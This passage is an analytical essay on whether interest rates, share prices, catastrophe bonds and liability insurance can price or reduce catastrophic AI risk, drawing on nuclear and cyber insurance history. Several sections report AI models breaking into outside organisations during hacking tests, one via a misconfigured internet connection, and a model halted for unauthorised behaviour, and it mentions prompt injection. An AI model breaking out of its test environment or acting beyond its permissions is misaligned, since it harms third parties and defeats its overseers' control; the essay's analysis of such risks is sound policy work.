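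In the formula given earlier, r = d + h + γg − u, the prospect of a boom raises the growth rate g and the prospect of extinction raises h. Chow and colleagues illustrate this with impatience d of 1%, γ equal to 1, and no uncertainty or danger. The real rate is 2% if consumption grows by 1% a year, but 31% if it grows by 30%.

Some researchers prefer interest rates to share prices for judging what markets expect from AI, because AI could raise or lower share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom might raise profits. A government might nationalise the developer, or the developer might not be listed. Even if profits did rise, higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today.

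To check whether expected growth raises interest rates, Chow and colleagues measured real rates in two ways. They used the yields on inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates directly, and ordinary bond yields minus the inflation that professional forecasters expected, which let them include many more of the 89 countries in their survey data. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points, which is roughly half of what the simple example implies and far outside anything in the data. Changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in rates. A test of causation using news of patents was still in progress.

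The evidence cited for the effect of mortality comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But these people were responding to a doctor or a test result, and it is less certain that a whole population would respond the same way to a warning about AI.

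When Halperin discussed the argument in March 2026, the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%. According to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he called this the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within historical norms and far below what it would be if investors expected 30% growth. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected even 5% growth. Technology companies were also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not anyone expects a transformation.

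A rough calculation suggests that the 30-year rate of 2.75% in 2026 is easy to reconcile with a general belief in a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, but difficult to reconcile with a belief in a 50% chance. If investors put the chance at 10%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years is worth 10% less to them, because in one case out of ten nobody will be there to receive the payment. That raises its yield by about 0.35 percentage points. A 10% chance of explosive growth starting soon would have nearly the same effect, because the payment would be worth almost nothing to people who had become hundreds of times richer. Halperin notes that long-term rates have risen by 3 or 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy, so an extra 0.35 points would be very hard to detect. A 50% chance of extinction would add about 2.3 points, leaving less than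 half a point of the 2.75% for everything else that affects the rate.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Some critics doubt that a boom would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues concede several exceptions. If AI leads to desirable new products, people may still value extra money highly once they are rich, and so keep saving. The same could happen if people care mainly about having as much as their neighbours, since a boom that enriches everybody equally wouldn't make anyone feel better off. AI could also make incomes so uncertain that people save more as a precaution. None of these exceptions affects the argument about extinction, because nobody would be alive to use the savings.

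If rates did rise, it would be unclear which outcome investors had in mind, as it is when bond yields move around model releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) prove in *Pricing Transformative AI* that, in a standard model, extinction and unlimited abundance affect asset prices identically, because both affect prices only through the date after which owning assets makes no difference to anyone.

The objection most relevant to Cowen's challenge is that investors have little reason to correct the rate if it is wrong. An investor can buy an underpriced share and wait for the profits. But someone who thinks interest rates are too low because the world may end profits from betting on a rise only if other investors become alarmed in time. A commenter on a related post by Chow and colleagues argues that no analyst will be paid to find out whether the probability of the world ending is 1% or 10%. On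 this view, 30-year rates might reflect only investors' habit of not thinking about the question, much like the neglect of terrorism before 2001.

The original blog post by Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They favour trusting the market. High real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede fast growth, which gives their view some support. But the bond record covers only ordinary booms and slumps, after which investors could still collect their money.

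### How limited liability cuts off the signal

Even investors who estimate the danger correctly will price only the losses they would bear themselves. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $100 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. An insurer that has sold the developer a $50 million policy expects to pay at most $500,000.

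The table repeats the calculation for smaller accidents, assuming that the courts make the developer pay for all the harm it can afford:

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm | Shareholders' expected loss | Fall in the share price | Insurer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0.07% | $0.5m |
| $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $15 billion | 1% | $0.5m |
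| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $15 billion | 1% | $0.5m |

Any harm beyond the value of the company has no further effect on its share price, so a shareholder has no financial reason to distinguish an accident that costs $1.5 trillion from one that costs $10 trillion or kills everybody. The insurer's calculation stops changing at a much lower level of harm, $50m.

A fall of 1% is also too small to distinguish from normal daily movements. With the 2% standard deviation assumed earlier for daily abnormal returns, a move would have to be about 4% to stand out, and Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on one day in November. If an incident convinced investors that the chance of the $10 trillion accident had doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected harm would rise by another $100 billion, but the share price would fall by only about one more percentage point.

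The remaining $85 billion of expected harm falls on the victims. Some of them are listed companies, so part of it could show up in other share prices, but it would be spread across many companies. If half of the $85 billion fell on companies with a combined value of $50 trillion, their shares would lose less than 0.1%. Anyone who argues from calm markets is looking for an effect of about this size in a broad share index.

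### Which AI losses insurers can cover

Many AI losses are far smaller than this. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a classification by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen. He considers three kinds of loss manageable under carefully written policies: operational errors with a clear cause and a limited cost, certain liability claims, and cyber incidents in which the attacker used AI. He considers losses much harder to insure if they strike many organisations at once, if nobody can say who is responsible, or if they belong to extreme scenarios with little historical data.

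By this classification, Hugging Face's own costs from the July break-in were insurable. It was less clear whether OpenAI's liability for those costs was insurable, because it is unsettled who is legally responsible for an agent's conduct. Courts could settle that question over time. More data could help insurers with some of the unfamiliar scenarios, though less than it has with fires or car accidents, because AI changes so quickly. Reported incidents and lawsuits grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year in the four databases Eling used. He warns against treating these figures as estimates of losses, since they also reflect wider use of AI and more thorough reporting.

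Customers depend on the same few models, and neither courts nor data can change that. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by Cristian Trout of the specialist insurer AIUC and more than 30 co-authors. If an insurer has 1,000 customers and 800 of them are split about evenly among these three providers, a serious flaw in one provider's model could produce about 267 claims at once. Doubling the number of customers would double the insurer's premiums, but also the number of simultaneous claims it could face, so growth doesn't make its losses more predictable relative to its income. An insurer can offset its exposure to Florida hurricanes by selling policies in Japan, but that may not help with a flawed model, because companies in Japan may be using it too.

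Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers write explicit cover for AI but, for now, exclude losses that arise when a model provider further up the supply chain fails. This would make the remaining risk easier to price, but it would leave customers without cover for the failure that is most likely to hit all of them together and that they can do the least about. Eling is similarly cautious, recommending narrow cover, low limits, and prices based on imagined scenarios as well as past claims.

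Insurance also pays only for direct damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Most of that loss would fall on people with no policy and nobody to sue.

### Catastrophe bonds as a way to find a price

Investors might take on some of the losses that insurers can't. Eling expects such arrangements to become more important. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds for the most extreme AI risks, alongside government backstops and a mutual insurer for developers.

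Some catastrophe bonds planned for the AI industry would mainly cover severe natural disasters, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, rather than harm done by AI systems. Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that in April 2026 insurers were considering bonds of up to $1 billion for a single data centre or a group of them. Lenders wanted the bonds because some projects cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than insurers could cover alone. A rise in the yield on such a bond might mean that investors had become more worried about earthquakes near the data centre, but it would give no information about how the models inside it behave. Insurers were also planning separate investments to cover cyberattacks and business interruption at data centres. The prices of these might be slightly more informative, but they too would concern damage to the data centre, and an agent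 can do most of its harm elsewhere.

A bond that covered harm by AI systems would have an advantage over the trades that Cowen recommends. Investors would hand over their money at the start, to be held in safe assets, so the sponsor (the organisation buying the protection) wouldn't depend on their ability to pay later. Caplan's bet also relies on prepayment, but Colburn can spend his $250 at once, whereas the bond's sponsor would receive the money only after a disaster. The bond could therefore protect the sponsor in a catastrophe that bankrupted banks, but not in one that killed everybody.

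The second advantage is that investors would have a reason to study the risk. On a $1 billion bond that loses everything if the disaster happens, the expected loss is $90m a year higher if the yearly chance is 10% rather than 1%, which is enough to pay several analysts to estimate that chance.

The yield wouldn't translate directly into a probability, however. Suppose the bond pays 6 percentage points more than a safe investment. Investors might put the chance of disaster at 3% and want twice their expected loss, or put it at 1% and want six times. Multiples as high as six have occurred even for earthquakes, as in Berkshire Hathaway's contract with California. Investors might want an even higher multiple for an AI catastrophe because it would probably also hurt their other holdings, which an earthquake usually doesn't. Changes in the yield would be easier to interpret than its level. Subtracting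 any change in hurricane bond yields would make them clearer still by removing much of the effect of scarce capital.

The sponsor would also have to define the disaster. A hurricane bond can depend on a measured wind speed, but there is no comparable measurement for an AI system that gets out of control. The bond could instead pay out if insured losses from a single flaw in one model exceeded $5 billion. Somebody would have to decide whether thousands of claims had the same cause, and the evidence might come late. A bond that matured in August 2026 would have repaid its investors in full before the public learned of the May break-ins by Google's model.

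A simpler trigger, such as a named model being unavailable for 72 hours, would be quick to verify, but investors would mostly be pricing outages. It would pay out if the developer shut the model down as a precaution, but not if the model stayed online and corrupted its customers' records without being noticed.

For either trigger, investors would need to know how many companies use each model, what those companies allow it to do, and how often the model has already done something it shouldn't. Developers hold much of this information. If a developer sponsored the bond, investors might suspect that it was buying protection because of something it had found in its records, and demand a higher yield or refuse to buy. Independent access to those records would make the bond easier to sell and its price more informative.

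An insurer has a better motive to sponsor such a bond, since it could pass on to investors the risk of simultaneous claims, which it can't diversify away. But if the bond raised $1 billion and yielded 6 percentage points more than the safe rate, the insurer would have to pay investors $60 million a year on top of what the safe assets earn. An insurer whose policies cover AI losses without mentioning them collects no premium for that cover, and would have to start charging for it before it could afford the bond.

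Anthropic has warned its investors that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. A developer has reason to buy protection against such a loss, but only up to its own value. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion caused a $10 trillion accident, its shareholders would gain nothing from having paid for protection against the other $8.5 trillion of harm, because they would never have had to pay for that harm.

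## Whether insurance can change how AI developers behave

Insurers sometimes make their customers safer. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags, because safer cars meant fewer claims to pay. Supporters of regulation by insurance hope insurers could do something similar for AI by inspecting developers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the most dangerous.

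Insurance can also make customers less careful, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, and applies the answer to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Trout works for the specialist AI insurer AIUC, so he has a stake in the idea, though AIUC did not fund the paper.

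### From a lawsuit to a safer model

The argument for regulation by insurance has four steps:

1. Courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, so developers want insurance.
2. An insurer inspects a developer before selling it a policy, because the insurer will lose money if it misjudges the risk.
3. The insurer sets the premium according to what it finds, or refuses to sell the policy.
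4. The developer makes its models safer to get better terms.

Insurance can leave the public less safe than no insurance if the insurer doesn't inspect the developer's precautions. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500m of harm, and its insurer charges the expected loss of $10m. A monitoring system that costs $3m a year would halve the chance. Without insurance, the developer would install the system to save an expected $5m in damages. With insurance but no inspection, the premium stays at $10m either way, so the developer has no financial reason to spend the $3m. If the insurer inspects the system and lowers the premium to $5m, the developer saves a net $2m a year by installing it.

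There is some evidence that inspection works. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They tended to be safer drivers already, and became 30% safer under monitoring.

The effect of insurance on companies seems to depend on the kind of accident. Research on pollution suggests that insurance reduces rare, serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increases frequent, minor pollution. Trout expects insurers to be most useful for rare, serious AI accidents too. A developer whose chatbot often gives wrong answers will lose customers, so it has good reason to fix the fault even without an insurer. It has much less reason to prevent a rare accident that mainly harms people who never bought its product.

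### Where each step can fail

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, and a very rich one may not need insurance. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. In 2025 he thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves, but many startups could not. He was less sure about Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. Investors now value it at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

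Trout worries more about developers that could pay but underestimate the danger. They are racing for market share, their safety research partly benefits their rivals, and startup founders tend to be overconfident. Executives who don't expect a catastrophe will see little point in insuring against one, so Trout concludes that governments would have to make this insurance compulsory. The head of Testudo, however, says the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, and evidently thinks insurers aren't offering enough.

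Insurers may also sell cover without inspecting much. When they enter a new market, they often offer small policies and adjust the price as claims come in. This can work for common, minor losses, but for catastrophic risks, the first claim could come from a disaster that an inspection should have prevented.

Competition makes it harder for insurers to inspect developers carefully. If one insurer wants to examine a developer's logs for a month and another sends a two-page questionnaire, the developer may well choose the questionnaire. An insurer that pays to find out which safeguards work may also lose customers to a rival that copies the findings and charges less. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100m get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Munich Re's policy for AI errors has a limit of up to $50m, below that level, although a specialist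 may still look closely.

Even insurers that inspect AI developers may be unable to set premiums based on what they find. Schwarcz and Wolff, critics of regulation by insurance whom Trout discusses, doubt that insurers can tell which developers are more dangerous. Insurers would probably base premiums on a company's size and the industries that use its products. Such premiums would encourage developers to deploy fewer models, but not to deploy them more carefully. Trout thinks this would still do some good, because competition may be leading developers to deploy too much too soon.

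Finally, a developer might respond to its insurer by hiding mistakes instead of preventing them. An insurer loses money when its customer is liable, not whenever its customer causes harm, and hiding evidence of a mistake can be cheaper than preventing the next one. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so it gains less from hiding carelessness.

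Even an accurate premium may be too small to change a developer's behavior. Trout would require each frontier developer to carry at least $2 billion of cover. A premium of 10% of the limit, near the top of what insurers told him they might charge for a smaller policy, would cost $200 million a year. If an insurer offered a 25% discount for better safeguards, the developer would save $50 million. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about nine hours, so it would have little reason to delay a model for six weeks to get the discount. An insurer could apply much more pressure by refusing cover, but only if the developer couldn't legally operate without it.

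A large company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that covers only its parent. The premium then stays within the company. The developer still pays for its accidents, so it still has a reason to avoid them. But nobody outside the company has to agree with its estimate of the danger, and if the developer underestimates the danger, its captive will too. Trout would not let captives satisfy the insurance requirement.

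### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

In the early days of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed both problems by clarifying who would have to pay after an accident, capping the total, requiring operators to carry insurance and committing government money for losses beyond what the insurance covered. In return, insurers pooled their capacity in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

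ANI does much of what supporters of regulation by insurance want. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants, and their findings determine an "Engineering Rating Factor" that can add a surcharge to the premium. These ratings correlate with the reports of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The inspectors therefore seem to detect real differences between plants, unless they partly rely on the regulator's findings.

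It is less clear that ANI's inspections prevented accidents. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, when the insurance scheme had been in place for 22 years. Nobody can say how many such accidents there would have been without the scheme.

Trout also cites evidence that insurers understood the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was one per 20,000 years. With a hundred reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, and the government figure implies one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers may have charged high premiums because they were unsure of the probability, rather than because they knew it was high. The study also appeared two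 years after Three Mile Island, so insurers may already have learned from that accident.

After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL's policyholders own it, so each has a direct interest in preventing the others' losses. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a policy from NEIL, and a poor INPO inspection can now raise its premiums.

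Trout regards the result as unusually successful self-regulation, and notes that most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. The comparison between NEIL and ANI is imperfect, though, because NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, whereas ANI covers harm to the public. An operator has its own reasons to avoid wrecking its reactor, and Trout notes that moral hazard is usually worse when the victims are other people. Federal safety rules also became much stricter after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement either insurer caused.

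Three features of the nuclear industry probably helped. There were few operators, so inspectors could get to know them all. Each operator stood to lose from an accident at another's plant. And a regulator that could revoke licences backed the inspectors. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information to that regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An insurance surcharge would probably not have forced them out.

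A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies started to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Sharing the cost of accidents wasn't enough to make operators cooperate. A 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act had required all operators to contribute after a major accident at any plant, but they didn't set up their inspectorate and mutual until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

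### Cyber insurance after the pandemic

Many more insurers sell cyber cover than nuclear cover, and to far more varied customers. Cyber insurers' experience in the pandemic is therefore probably a better guide to what ordinary AI insurance would be like.

In 2017 American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims. This figure, the loss ratio, stayed low even though two large attacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya, together caused more than $3 billion of insured losses. The loss ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Employees had started working from home on systems their companies hadn't prepared for remote work, and criminals exploited the confusion, often with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers quickly raised premiums.

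Insurers also made security controls a condition of cover. A common one is multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides their password. An insurer can require it without knowing the exact probability of an attack, as long as it knows that attackers often get in with stolen passwords and that the control makes those passwords less useful.

Trout reports that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to pre-pandemic levels. Cyber rates were still falling in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marsh's index. The lower loss ratios don't prove that the controls reduced customers' losses, because a loss ratio also falls when insurers raise prices. An insurer that pays $70m of claims on $100m of premiums has a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 35% without any improvement in security.

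The later fall in prices is more informative, because an insurer that charges less and keeps the same loss ratio must be paying less in claims for each policy. But claims could have fallen for reasons other than insurers' requirements. Companies had time to secure their systems for remote work, and insurers limited or excluded the largest losses. Trout also attributes the surge in claims mainly to the pandemic, and if he is right, many of those claims would have stopped anyway.

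To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would have to compare customers whose insurer required them with similar customers whose insurer did not, over the same period. The rise and fall in premiums can't replace this comparison. Comparing companies that have multi-factor authentication with those that don't would be misleading, since companies that adopt it are probably more careful in other ways.

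Some evidence suggests that insurers also made some problems worse. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help customers reduce their liability by hiding damaging information, so other companies can't learn from the attack. Another study Trout cites found that new data and technology had changed insurers' advertising and pricing but had a "largely symbolic" effect on what insurers actually do.

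Insurers could still require AI developers to adopt simple controls. Trout suggests protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Insurers could also require an independent check that a model undergoing hacking tests can't reach the internet. Such a check might have caught the misconfiguration that gave Meta's model internet access, which Meta blamed for its break-in, according to KTVU. But insurers would have had to think of this requirement before the summer of 2026, and their exclusions suggest they were worried about other risks.

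### What a test before cover can detect

Before specialist insurers cover a model, they run simulations that amount to an audit of the technology, according to Hindustan Times. Large developers buy this insurance even when the coverage limit is far below their possible losses, because a policy shows regulators and investors that an outsider has assessed the risk. This gives developers a reason to submit to inspection regardless of how much the insurance would pay.

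In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues recommend using the scores from such tests to set premiums, in place of the long claims records that insurers have for fires and car accidents. They also recommend repeating the tests while the policy is in force. The length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so by the end of a one-year policy, a customer's agents might handle tasks eight times as long as when the insurer tested them.

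Tests measure common mistakes well but can easily miss rare ones. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, the chance was about 1 in 47,000 per run. An insurer that ran 1,000 similar tests would have had about a 2% chance of seeing a break-in. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, it would have needed about as many runs as Anthropic reviewed.

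The insurer's tests of the model might also have missed the risk. If a model can do harm only because someone connected it to the internet by mistake, an insurer could test it repeatedly in a properly sealed environment without seeing a break-in. The insurer would have to inspect the testing arrangements of the developer and its contractors as well as the model.

Most insurers probably do much less than this. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company can manage its risks adequately without a mature system, but the gap still suggests that some underwriters haven't asked their customers many questions.

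Insurers could share the cost of researching the safety of AI agents, and Trout and colleagues propose an industry body to do this. If all insurers paid for the research, none would have to fear rivals copying its results for free. Insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

### An industry mutual and a federal backstop

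For catastrophes, Trout proposes copying parts of the nuclear scheme. The law would require the few frontier developers to insure against specific disasters, including some that policies normally exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects supply to run out well before $2 billion, probably a little above $500 million.

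Trout would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that they own. Developers could lend it their engineers, share the results of safety research and keep any surplus. If they refused to form one, the government would make insurers set up a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents.

Such a mutual would give its members a strong interest in one another's safety. Suppose five developers each carry $2 billion of cover and pay $200 million a year in premiums. A single claim for the full amount would use up two years of everyone's premiums. If three developers had the same problem at once, as happened with the contractor Irregular, the claims could use up six years' worth.

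But the members of a mutual would also be competitors. Most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories and could tell each other about a faulty valve without losing customers. An AI developer that opened its records to a mutual's inspectors might reveal its next product to its rivals. The members might also agree to inspect each other lightly. Trout acknowledges the problem of trust and suggests that a government-approved mutual could at least protect developers from antitrust law when they agree on safety practices.

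The mutual would also need a credible way to deal with a member that ignored it. It could refuse cover, but if cover were compulsory, refusal would shut the member down, and a government that considers AI vital to the economy might not allow that. Trout says that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. A pool that the government forced to offer cover would have even less power to refuse. The nuclear inspectorate could turn to a regulator, but the controls that American developers accepted in September are voluntary. Trout also acknowledges that private inspection could discourage the government from building its own expertise.

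Some people in the industry want the federal government to cover losses beyond what insurers can pay, according to Hindustan Times. The effect on safety would depend on what the government charged. Suppose a developer can spend $50m a year on safeguards that lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Assume that insurers charge the expected loss and adjust the premium when the developer adds the safeguards:

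| Who pays for the accident | What the developer saves each year by adding the safeguards | Are they worth $50m to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays everything | $100m | Yes |
| An insurer pays the first $2 billion, and the government covers the rest free | $20m | No |
| The same, but the government charges a flat fee | $20m | No |
| The same, but the government charges according to the risk | $100m | Yes |

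The free backstop does the most harm when the developer could have paid for the accident without it. Even with no backstop, a developer with only $2 billion in assets would save at most $20 million by adopting the safeguards. Free protection would therefore weaken an existing incentive for the largest AI companies but might change little for a small startup.

The terrorism backstop of 2002 works more like a flat fee, since any surcharge falls on commercial policies in general. Trout has suggested that the government charge AI developers according to their risk, but officials would have as much trouble estimating that risk as insurers do. He thinks prediction markets might eventually help with the estimates.

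Refusing to create a backstop wouldn't completely solve the problem, because developers may still expect the government to rescue them after a disaster, or at least to pay for the emergency response. A formal scheme could charge them for some of that protection in advance.

### What developers did after the incidents

Developers made several expensive decisions about safety in the months after the Hugging Face attack. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns, according to KTVU. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so a falling share price can't have forced the decision, though private investors may have influenced it.

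Two months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

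Scripps News also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. It reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while KTVU and Mathur report only the delay in training. Amodei acknowledged that the setbacks had been costly.

He said that no security or safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He might not count the break-ins as the cause because the company had disclosed them four months earlier, but they could still have influenced what it considered an acceptable standard.

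These reports do not list insurers or the share price among the reasons for OpenAI's or Anthropic's decisions. This is weak evidence that insurers played no part, since insurance negotiations are usually private and a company would rather take credit for its own caution. The cost of the decisions is better evidence, because even a large discount on a $2 billion policy would be tiny compared with the cost of a six-week delay and the work of more than 100 engineers.

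The stock market is harder to rule out as an influence. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, which could make the company less reluctant to order another delay, though it can't have caused this one. But Scripps News describes Wall Street's expectations as a pressure Anthropic has to manage while keeping to its safety values. Investors who wanted faster growth would have preferred the original schedule.

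Amodei has asked for rules with more force than an insurance premium, including mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and the power to block the training or release of models that lack adequate safeguards. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees. Some outside inspection already happens without an insurer. The research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. An insurer could base its terms on such evaluators' findings, much as NEIL relies on INPO.

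Insurers might also influence executives directly. David Sacks suggested that the possibility of losing directors' cover over an internally reported safety problem could help enforce the voluntary agreement on internal controls. An executive who might have to pay damages personally would have a strong reason to fix the problem, probably stronger than a discount on the company's premiums.

But the same executive would have a reason to discourage employees from making such reports. That could do a lot of harm, since researchers' concerns led OpenAI to halt GPT-6.1 Astra. Insurers could reduce this risk by writing policies that deny cover only if executives ignored a report and protect those who acted on one promptly.
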